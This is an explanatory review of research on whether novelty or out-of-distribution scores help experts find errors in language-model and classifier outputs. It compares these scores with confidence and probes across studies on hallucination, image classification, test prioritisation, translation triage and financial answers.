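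One likely cause is the reference set. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to each task's own training examples, and their description mentions no step that removes wrong answers. These models were wrong most of the time, with error rates of 86 to 93 percent on the short questions. If the reference sets had similar error rates, the distances measured how far an answer lay from a collection of mostly wrong ones. For questions about nonexistent things, the published figures allow a rough check. The last AUROC is calculated from the average and the other two:

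| Model | Answers that accepted the false premise | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.8% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.3% | about 0.61 |

The AUROC was lowest for the model that gave the right response least often. When a model invents details about a nonexistent thing in almost every answer, the correct answer, "I have no record of this," is the unusual one, so it gets the highest novelty score and goes to the experts first. Three models are too few to establish this pattern, but it matches Gates and Taylor's warning about learning what is normal from data that isn't clean.

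Length may explain part of the result on answers from documents. The program averages the representations of all the tokens in an answer, and averages of many numbers vary less than averages of few, so longer answers should lie closer to the centre. If tokens were independent, the average for a 400-token answer would vary half as much as that for a 100-token answer. Longer answers were also wrong more often. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest.

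The distances may also have been badly estimated. A representation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million different entries, and the researchers had only 1,000 examples to estimate them from. Another result also suggests bad estimates. When the researchers averaged each answer's rank on Mahalanobis distance with its rank on average log-probability, the combined score had the same AUROC, to two decimal places, as log-probability alone on all four tasks. That would happen if nearly all the new answers lay farther out than the reference answers and so had almost the same rank, which is common when a covariance matrix is fitted to too few examples. Agnimo and colleagues list the choice of reference data, layer and method of shrinking the representation as possible reasons for the poor results. Their experiment is strong evidence against using these scores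 without modification, but weaker evidence that no distance could work.

### Learning from labelled errors

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, changed both the reference set and the way of measuring distance. Their method needs a set of answers with marks for quality, which can come from reference answers, people or another model. It has four steps:

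1. Keep only the answers that are correct, or good enough, as the reference set.
2. For each layer of the model, calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the individual tokens' representations in those answers.
3. For a new answer, measure each token's distance from that reference set and average the distances, which gives one number per layer.
4. Use linear regression on other marked answers to learn how to turn these numbers into a prediction of quality.

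The second step also provides far more data, since an answer with 200 tokens supplies 200 representations instead of one.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 11 sets of questions and summaries. Their main measure was the prediction–rejection ratio. To calculate it, a program discards answers in order of their scores, starting with the most suspect, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if it works as well as discarding the worst answers first. For example, if the average quality were 60 percent with random discarding, 90 percent with perfect discarding and 75 percent with the score, the ratio would be 0.5.

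Distances for whole answers had ratios close to or below zero on most sets, which agrees with Agnimo and colleagues' results. The exception was GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, where distance helped, but no more than the answer's total probability did. Measuring token by token improved the results on every set except one of dialogue summaries. Removing bad answers from the reference set also helped, most of all on TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions, where it raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. This is the best evidence that novelty can indicate error, because these scores had not yet been through the regression. But novelty here means distance from answers known to be good, not from everything a model has said before.

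These are the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B after the regression, using the relative distance:

| Task | Total probability of the answer | Distances with regression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
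| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Distance helped most with arithmetic, medical questions and exam questions. On trivia, distance was much worse than probability and added almost nothing when the two were combined. On questions about a passage, the combination was worse than probability alone.

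The regression's output is not purely a novelty score. The regression can give distance a negative weight at some layers, so that closeness to the reference set counts as a sign of error. The regression's success therefore shows that the distances contain information about errors, but not that the most distant answers are the wrong ones.

The method also works less well on kinds of question that it wasn't trained on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the ratio for the combined score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 for probability alone. On MMLU the ratio fell only from 0.82 to 0.68, still well above probability alone. A version that merges the rankings from the two scores stayed within 0.04 of probability alone on TruthfulQA, medical questions and dialogue summaries, and did better on science and exam questions.

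Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on picking out false claims within long answers, and reported AUROCs:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 |
| Distances with regression | 0.647 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.716 |
| Claim-conditioned probability and distances | 0.750 |

Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the model's alternative words would contradict the claim, so it ignores uncertainty that is only about wording. It was clearly better than distance alone, but adding distance improved it slightly.

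The method did nearly as well on most sets with 200 to 500 marked answers as with 2,000 to 5,000. It added 5 to 8 percent to the model's running time, while methods that sample several answers added 315 to 700 percent. A service whose experts already check outputs would collect enough marked answers within a day or so, but it would also need access to the model's internal representations.

### Small and old models

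The models in these experiments have 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024. Researchers needed models whose training text or internal representations they could inspect. Agnimo and colleagues also needed models whose answers the RAGTruth annotators had already marked.

Current models could give different results, partly because they are right more often. OpenAI found major errors in only 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses in ChatGPT, so an unfiltered archive of them would contain far fewer wrong answers than a reference set that is 90 percent wrong. Right answers would then rarely look unfamiliar, and distances might no longer do worse than guessing. But a larger model's wrong answers still come from the same model as its right ones, so if Agnimo and colleagues' explanation is correct, a more accurate reference set might only raise the AUROC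 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

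## What have image classifiers and software testing shown about novelty and error?

Researchers tried novelty scores on classifiers before trying them on language models. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", so a program can easily check its answers. In these experiments, novelty was usually a weaker sign of error than the classifier's own confidence, and methods good at spotting novel inputs were often worse at spotting mistakes. Novelty helped most when researchers combined it with confidence.

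### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a classifier in use and rejects answers that look unsafe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish two jobs that such a monitor could do. One is to reject inputs that don't come from the same source as the training data. The other is to reject inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They call the inputs that a classifier $f$ gets right its scope,

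$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label of input $x$. The scope belongs to one particular classifier, so two classifiers that learned from the same images can have different scopes. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data.

A monitor that rejects novel inputs can fail in two ways. It can reject a novel input that the classifier gets right, or accept a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues consider the second failure more dangerous in safety-critical uses.

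It is also hard to say where novelty begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the original images to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. A monitor that treats every image at factor 2 as out-of-distribution would reject about four right answers for every wrong one.

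### A perfect novelty detector

Guérin and colleagues simulated an ideal novelty detector to find out how much it would achieve. They knew which images came from the training source, so they could reject all the others and nothing else. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and used two classifiers, which made 54 scenarios. A third of the unfamiliar sets contained new classes, a third contained distorted images, and a third contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

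Detecting unfamiliar images should catch errors best when those images belong to new classes, because a classifier that knows only cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly. Even then, in most scenarios a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed more than 7 percent of the errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were distorted or adversarial, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

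The size of this gap depends on the proportion of novel images. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier gets wrong, a perfect novelty detector flags 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 percent. If it contains 500 such images, the detector flags half of the errors. Tests with many novel images therefore make novelty look like a better sign of error than it would be in a service where novel inputs are rare.

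Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were judged on catching errors or catching novel images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the internal representations of the training images and rejects anything outside it. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but didn't stand out as much at catching novel images.

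Removing training images that the classifier had misclassified from Outside-the-Box's reference set raised the average share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the same step helped much more on some question sets for language models. One likely reason is that the image reference sets contained fewer errors to remove, since one classifier had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

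### What the detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors don't measure novelty properly. These detectors rely on a classifier that has learned only to tell its own classes apart. Some measure whether an input's internal representation is far from those of the training images. Others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, but neither measurement is the same as whether the input came from a different source.

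A classifier can represent an unfamiliar input much as it represents familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it correctly labelled 95 percent of new pictures from these categories. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' representations almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because dogs share the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance, which also did badly on language models, had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling the dogs from the familiar images.

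The distance also includes differences that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the two, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Larger models reduced the problem, but slowly. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, a program that had seen both kinds of image in advance scored more than 0.05 below a perfect AUROC on the hardest comparison.

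Low confidence is a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar, for a different reason. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects that each have a valid label. Classifiers are unsure about these photographs, although they come from the same source as the training data. Confidence separated them from truly unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often pass a confidence test. When Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images passed too, on average across 14 models.

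The first of these failures is partly useful for finding mistakes, though, because a classifier that is unsure whether to answer "desk" or "lamp" is more likely to give an answer that is marked wrong, wherever the photograph came from.

The researchers found the same problem in text. They used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3 percent accurate on sentence pairs like those it was trained on. More than 95 percent of pairs from another collection, SNLI, passed the threshold, so the score was no better than a random one at detecting unfamiliar pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs.

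### Why a better model of the data can be a worse detector

A generative model, which learns how probable each input is, might seem to solve the problem. Language models belong to this family. But Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the probability of an input under the familiar source, $p(x)$, doesn't determine whether the input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

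$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

and the top half requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like.

In one example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are numbers from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar numbers perfectly gives 2 and −2 the same probability, so it rates them as equally unfamiliar, even though 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar numbers far below zero rates larger numbers as more unfamiliar, which is the best possible ranking here, with an AUROC of 0.92. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar conflict with real images. Their statistical model of ImageNet representations detected unfamiliar images better as they made it fit the familiar data less well.

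### Are novelty detectors worse at finding errors?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested this directly. They took six methods designed for detecting novel images and used them to rank a classifier's answers to familiar images, some right and some wrong. The comparison was plain confidence, meaning the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label. These are the AUROCs for four of the methods, averaged over three classifiers:

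| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LogitNorm | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Energy score | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.75 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten. Outlier exposure and LogitNorm change how the classifier learns, while the energy score and ODIN calculate a new score from a trained classifier. All six methods did worse than plain confidence for every classifier on both sets, although outlier exposure came very close on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found similar results on ImageNet and confirmed that the methods did detect novel images, as intended.

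They explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rules for the two jobs. To avoid errors, a monitor should accept an answer if

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \geq 1 - c$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, and $c$ is the cost of rejecting an answer when an error costs 1. To screen out novel inputs, it should accept if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

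where the top and bottom of the first fraction are how probable the input is under the familiar and unfamiliar sources, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are familiar. The first rule rejects inputs that lie between two classes, and the second rejects inputs that are rare in the familiar source compared with the unfamiliar one.

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes using one measurement. The measurements follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier picks the closer centre:

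| Measurement | How common it is (density) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.00007 | almost 0 |

A review that starts with the rarest inputs would check the input at 6 first, although it clearly belongs to the second class. The input at 0 is about 800 times as common, and the classifier can only guess its label. Checking the input at 6 first makes more sense if a third class exists, because the input might belong to that class and the classifier would be confidently wrong. Novelty helps catch that kind of error, while low confidence helps catch errors on inputs like the one at 0.

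Zhu and colleagues tested only familiar images in this comparison, so the results show that novelty detectors are bad at ranking errors among familiar inputs, but not how to handle a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Scoring both at once

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on mixtures of familiar and novel images. It compared two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes a piece of one training picture into another. CutMix improved accuracy slightly and made it easier to detect images of handwritten digits, which were novel to the classifier. But it made the classifier's confidence a worse guide to its errors on familiar images. The standard classifier did better on the paper's combined measures of detecting novel images and detecting errors on familiar ones.

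They then gave a monitor two scores, one for novelty and one for confidence, and accepted an answer only if it passed a threshold on each. To measure the results, they calculated the error rate among accepted answers at every level of acceptance and took the average. Accepting a novel image counted as an error. These are the average error rates with plain confidence and the Mahalanobis distance:

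| Images | Confidence only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with similar novel images | 20.3% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with very different novel images | 36.8% | 46.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet with similar novel images | 24.1% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet with very different novel images | 9.8% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

On its own, the distance was never better than confidence, but it helped as a second check, mostly when the novel images looked very different from the familiar ones. On ImageNet with very different novel images, adding the distance to confidence reduced the average error by about a fifth.

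These figures are biased in favor of the combination, because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test images at each level of acceptance, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test with a different novelty score, ReAct. They chose the thresholds on one mixture of images and applied them to another, then measured the result with the F1 score, which balances how many accepted answers are right against how many right answers are accepted. The combination still did slightly better, scoring 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for novelty alone.

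### Ranking tests to find faults early

Software testers have much the same problem as experts reviewing a language model's outputs. They may have thousands of recorded, unlabeled inputs to a classifier, and a person has to label each one. They want to rank the inputs so that the ones the classifier gets wrong come up early.

The usual measure of such a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If a ranking of $N$ inputs puts the $M$ errors at positions $t_1$ to $t_M$, then

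$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

A random ranking has an APFD of about 0.5. For a ranking of five outputs with errors in first and fourth place, the APFD is 1 − 5/10 + 1/10, or 0.6. If $e$ is the error rate, the APFD equals $(1 - e) \times \text{AUROC} + e/2$, so a perfect ranking scores $1 - e/2$, or 0.75 when half the inputs are errors.

Testers' version of a novelty score is called surprise. It measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared surprise scores with simple measures of uncertainty on three sets of images and one of film reviews, which a classifier had to label positive or negative. Results can vary with chance events during training, so they repeated the experiments with 100 separately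 trained models for each set. They also made harder versions of the test sets by adding corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures and reviews with typing errors. These are the APFDs for two surprise scores and plain confidence:

| Test set | Distance-based surprise | Mahalanobis surprise | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| With corrupted digits | 69.7% | 68.6% | 88.1% |
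| Clothing | 76.7% | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| With corrupted clothing | 71.5% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| Photographs | 61.2% | 56.1% | 70.8% |
| With corrupted photographs | 57.9% | 53.0% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
| With corrupted reviews | 65.2% | 64.1% | 68.9% |

Both surprise scores beat a random ranking on every set, so novelty was a sign of error here. But plain confidence beat them every time, including on the sets with corrupted inputs, where novelty should help most. Confidence was also faster, ranking the digits in about a second, compared with nearly 18 minutes for distance-based surprise.

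Distance-based surprise, the better of the two, divides an input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by that example's distance to the nearest one of another class. A high score can therefore mean that the input is unusual or that it lies where two classes are close together.

### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

In September 2026 another group built a ranking method from both ideas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, call it DuFP. For each new input, it finds the distance $r_c$ from the input's representation to a nearby training example of each class $c$, such as the tenth nearest. From these distances it estimates how densely the class fills that part of the space, and then calculates two scores. Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. Atypicality is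 1 divided by the density of the predicted class. DuFP takes logarithms, rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the test set, and combines them:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{ambiguity}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{atypicality}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts. Suppose the classes are equally large, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the test set has three inputs:

| Input | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival class | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined |
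|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between two classes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Far from both | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each score alone misses one of the two suspicious inputs, and the combination puts both ahead of the typical one.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested DuFP on four sets of images and two of text, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. It had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. On average it improved on the uncertainty methods by 4.6 to 7.9 percent. The improvement can't all be attributed to novelty, because DuFP's ambiguity score also uses labelled training examples, while plain confidence uses only the classifier's probabilities.

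The same experiments make surprise look worse than it is. Most surprise scores came out near 50 percent, no better than a random ranking, but the researchers had converted them into a measure of coverage. This measure divides the range of surprise into 1,000 intervals and picks inputs to fill as many intervals as possible, so the early picks mix ordinary and surprising inputs instead of putting the most surprising first. For the handwritten digits, Weiss and Tonella got roughly 65 percent from this version of distance-based surprise and 92.5 percent from ranking inputs directly by their surprise scores.

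Confidence failed on some adversarial images. In DuFP's tests with attacked pictures of clothing, photographs and house numbers, plain confidence scored between 49.6 and 51.6 percent. On the house numbers, ranking images by how many of the classifier's internal units were strongly active scored 69.4 percent, the best result of any method. Weiss and Tonella had warned that adversarial images can bias tests the other way, in favor of confidence, because some attacks change an image only just enough to flip its label and leave the classifier unsure. In an earlier study that used such images, an uncertainty score reached more than 98 percent. The signal that works on attacked inputs therefore depends on whether the attack leaves the classifier confident.

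### What carries over to free text

Language models, too, can produce familiar outputs that are wrong and unfamiliar outputs that are right, but the strongest link between novelty and error in classifiers doesn't apply to them. A classifier must be wrong about an image from a new class because the right label isn't on its list. A language model isn't limited to a list of labels, so it can answer a question on a new subject correctly or respond "I don't know."

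These experiments also measured how novel the inputs were. A classifier with ten labels can't produce a novel output, so none of this work tested whether an unusual answer is more likely to be wrong. The results apply more directly to flagging unfamiliar questions for review than to flagging unfamiliar answers.

Confidence is harder to measure in free text than in classification. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across its labels, so a high probability for "cat" leaves little for any other label. A language model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. This may be one reason that average log-probability detected errors less well in Agnimo and colleagues' tests than plain confidence did in Zhu and colleagues'. Confidence may therefore be easier for novelty to outperform in free text, although novelty did worse there as well.

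DuFP would need changes to work on free text, because its ambiguity score requires a list of rival classes and labelled examples of each. Semantic entropy is the nearest equivalent. It treats the different meanings among a model's sampled answers as the rival classes, but it misses errors that the model repeats across those answers.

Some services use language models as classifiers, for example to sort complaints into ten categories, and the evidence applies almost directly to them. It supports reviewing the least confident answers first and using novelty as a second check, mainly to catch complaints that fit none of the categories.

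## How many wrong outputs does a novelty-first review miss?

A review with a small budget uses only the top of a ranking, and two measures describe what experts find there. Lift is the error rate among the outputs selected for review divided by the error rate among all outputs. Capture is the share of all wrong outputs that the review reaches. Suppose a service produces $N$ outputs, of which $W$ are wrong, and experts review $B$ of them and come across $k$ wrong ones. Then

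$$\text{lift} = \frac{k/B}{W/N}, \qquad \text{capture} = \frac{k}{W} = \frac{B}{N} \times \text{lift}$$

The share of errors a review reaches equals the share of outputs reviewed multiplied by the lift. Random review has an average lift of 1, so checking 2 percent of outputs reaches about 2 percent of the errors. Checking the same share using a ranking with a lift of 5 reaches 10 percent of the errors and misses the other 90 percent.

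### An invented example

Suppose a service has 10,000 outputs and a novelty score that labels a tenth of them novel. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Outputs | Error rate | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Familiar | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.5% | 650 |

Here, 450 of the 650 errors, or 69 percent, are in familiar outputs, even though novel outputs are four times as likely to be wrong. The novelty label has an AUROC of about 0.61, close to what word counts for questions achieved on the two open question sets.

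If experts review 500 novel outputs, they find 100 errors, or 15 percent of the total (the capture). Random review would find about 33, so the novelty score roughly triples the number found (a lift of 20/6.5, or about 3.1). The experts still miss 550 errors, 450 of them in familiar outputs.

With 1,000 reviews, the experts could check every novel output and find 200 errors, or 31 percent of the total. After that, the novelty label would no longer help them choose which outputs to review, and they would find about five errors in each further 100 reviews.

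### When do novel outputs contain most of the errors?

Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are novel, and suppose a novel output is $r$ times as likely to be wrong as a familiar one. The errors among novel and familiar outputs are then in the proportion $qr$ to $1 - q$, so the novel outputs contain most of the errors only if

$$r > \frac{1 - q}{q}$$

| Share of outputs that are novel | How many times likelier to be wrong they must be |
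|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

In the invented example, a tenth of the outputs are novel, so more than 45 percent of those would have to be wrong for them to contain most of the errors. If only 1 percent were novel, they could not contain most of the errors, because their error rate would have to be more than 99 times the familiar outputs' rate of 5 percent, which is impossible.

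If novel and familiar outputs both had an error rate of 6.5 percent, reviewing 500 novel outputs would find about 33 errors, the same as reviewing 500 random ones. The lift can also fall below 1, which means that novelty-first review finds fewer errors than random review. For GPT-5.2's answers to Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists, checking the less famous names first would have had a lift of about 0.83.

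### What any ranking can achieve

Experts can't find more errors than the number of answers they review, so capture can't exceed $B/W$. In the invented example, a perfect ranking would reach 500 of the 650 errors, or 77 percent. The limit is much lower for the earlier service, where ten experts can check 960 answers a day and 4,800 contain a major error. Even a perfect ranking would miss 80 percent of those errors, and a score with a lift of 10 would miss about 90 percent.

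Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how close two methods come to this limit when experts can check only 5 percent of answers. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, and from MATH, a harder set. The first method asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". The second was a probe trained on the model's internal representations during that same check. The limits are calculated from the error rates:

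| Model and test | Answers that were wrong | Highest possible capture | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

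The probe's capture was much lower in the last row (10.1 percent) than in the first (48.7 percent). Yet nearly every answer it selected in the last row was wrong, compared with about six in ten in the first. Capture figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the error rates and budgets are similar.

Neither method is a novelty score, and the probe needs graded answers from the same task. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one test and used it on the other, it did worse in five of six cases than asking the model.

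Their results also show why AUROC can mislead someone with a small review budget. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, asking the model had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 versus 0.858), but the probe caught more errors in the top 5 percent. Gulati and Wunder proved that, for a given error rate, AUROC determines the capture averaged over all possible budgets, by the same formula that links AUROC to APFD in software testing. That average gives reviewing 80 percent of outputs, which few services could do, as much weight as reviewing 5 percent.

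They also give a formula for the error rate among the outputs that nobody checks, where $e$ is the error rate among all outputs:

$$\text{error rate among unreviewed outputs} = e \times \frac{1 - \text{capture}}{1 - B/N}$$

In the invented example, reviewing the 500 most novel outputs lowers the error rate among the rest from 6.5 percent to 5.8 percent (6.5% × 0.846/0.95). Once the experts have checked all 1,000 novel outputs, the rate is 5 percent, and reviewing familiar outputs doesn't lower it further.

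Reaching a low error rate can take a lot of review even with a better ranking. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model had to work out when each of 136 patients moved from one line of treatment to the next, with clinicians' decisions as the standard. To bring the remaining error rate down to 5 percent, clinicians had to review 112 patients in random order, 84 when the model's least confident cases came first, and 63, or 46 percent of all patients, with the researchers' own selection method.

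### Ranking translations by novelty

The closest thing to a direct test of novelty-first review is a translation study. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. This produced 46,479 translations, far more than the few people who read Pali well could check.

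Metzger scored each Pali passage for novelty against other Pali texts. The score rises if a passage has many rare words and rare sequences of letters, and falls if it repeats stock formulas or closely resembles other passages. Three stronger models then compared 3,000 of the translations with an existing human translation and marked the errors. Metzger weighted these results to estimate that 12.2 percent of all the translations contained an error and 2.9 percent a major one.

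A second score measured how far each translation lay from the other two models' translations of the same passage. This is a novelty score for the output itself, with the other two translations as a very small reference set. These are the estimates for a review of 20 percent of the translations:

| Ranking | All errors caught | Major errors caught | Reviewed translations with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
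| Random order | 20% | 20% | 88% |
| Novelty of the passage | 39.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% |
| Distance from other translations | 31.4% | 40.9% | 80.8% |
| Both, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | 38.4% | 60.6% | 76.6% |

Reviewing translations of the most novel fifth of passages had a lift of nearly 2 for all errors and 2.4 for major ones. It still missed 61 percent of all errors and about half of the major ones, and three-quarters of the reviewed translations had no error. These figures imply that the reviewed translations were about 2.6 times as likely as the rest to contain an error, and 3.8 times as likely to contain a major one. Both ratios are below 4, the break-even point at which reviewing a fifth of the outputs catches half the errors.

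The novelty of the translation was a weaker guide to errors than the novelty of the passage. Combining the two helped with major errors, though the 60.6 percent figure is somewhat inflated because Metzger chose the weights using the same marked translations. On passages held back from that choice, the combination caught an average of 54.9 percent of major errors.

Novelty was more useful at the very top of the ranking. Metzger had first ranked the translations by an equal mixture of both scores and the distance between the passage's embedding and the translation's. Of the 500 highest-ranked translations, about 1 percent of the total, 49.6 percent contained an error and 28 percent a major one. These rates were about 4 times the overall rate for all errors and nearly 10 times the overall rate for major ones. But these 500 contained only 4 percent of all the errors and 10 percent of the major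 ones. Of the lowest-ranked fifth of translations, 10 percent had an error, not far below the overall rate of 12.2 percent.

Models marked the translations, so Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of their marks. The models had missed very few errors, but Metzger accepted about a third of the translations they had marked as wrong. The models were more reliable on major errors, so the capture figures for those are more trustworthy. The 500 translations were chosen to be difficult, and the models probably agree with Metzger more often on ordinary ones.

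The three stronger models also scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the human version, and these scores identified major errors better than novelty did. Among the 3,000 marked translations, reviewing the 20 percent with the lowest scores caught 94.7 percent of major errors, compared with 71.0 percent for the combined novelty score. This comparison favors the models because they had also marked the errors. When Metzger's marks replaced theirs on the 500 checked translations, reviewing by model score caught 73.6 percent.

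### Confident errors in financial answers

A ranking can catch many errors overall and still do badly at catching confident ones. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with about 6,100 questions, written by financial analysts, that require finding figures in company filings and calculating with them. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered every question. Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Confident errors made up 19 percent of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14 percent from Gemma-2-9B and 5 percent from Llama-3.1-8B.

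Wang compared two methods that use only the model's output with two probes of its internal states. One output method asked the model whether its answer was true. The other was a small classifier that combined this result with log-probabilities. One probe read the model's internal state just before it began to answer, and the other read it throughout the answer. These are the shares of confident errors that each method caught when experts could review 20 percent of all answers:

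| Model | Asking the model | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Random review would catch 20 percent of confident errors. The output methods caught between 7 and 25 percent, hardly better than chance for two models and much worse for Llama. But they caught 32 to 38 percent of all errors, because they were good at finding answers the model was unsure about. Most of Llama's errors were of that kind, and they filled the review queue, leaving little room for the confident ones.

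The probes caught 26 to 40 percent of the confident errors. The probe that read the model's state before it answered did about as well as the other, which suggests that much of the useful information is about the question rather than the answer. This gives some support for flagging questions, but Wang didn't test novelty scores, and a probe can respond to features of a question unrelated to how unfamiliar it is.

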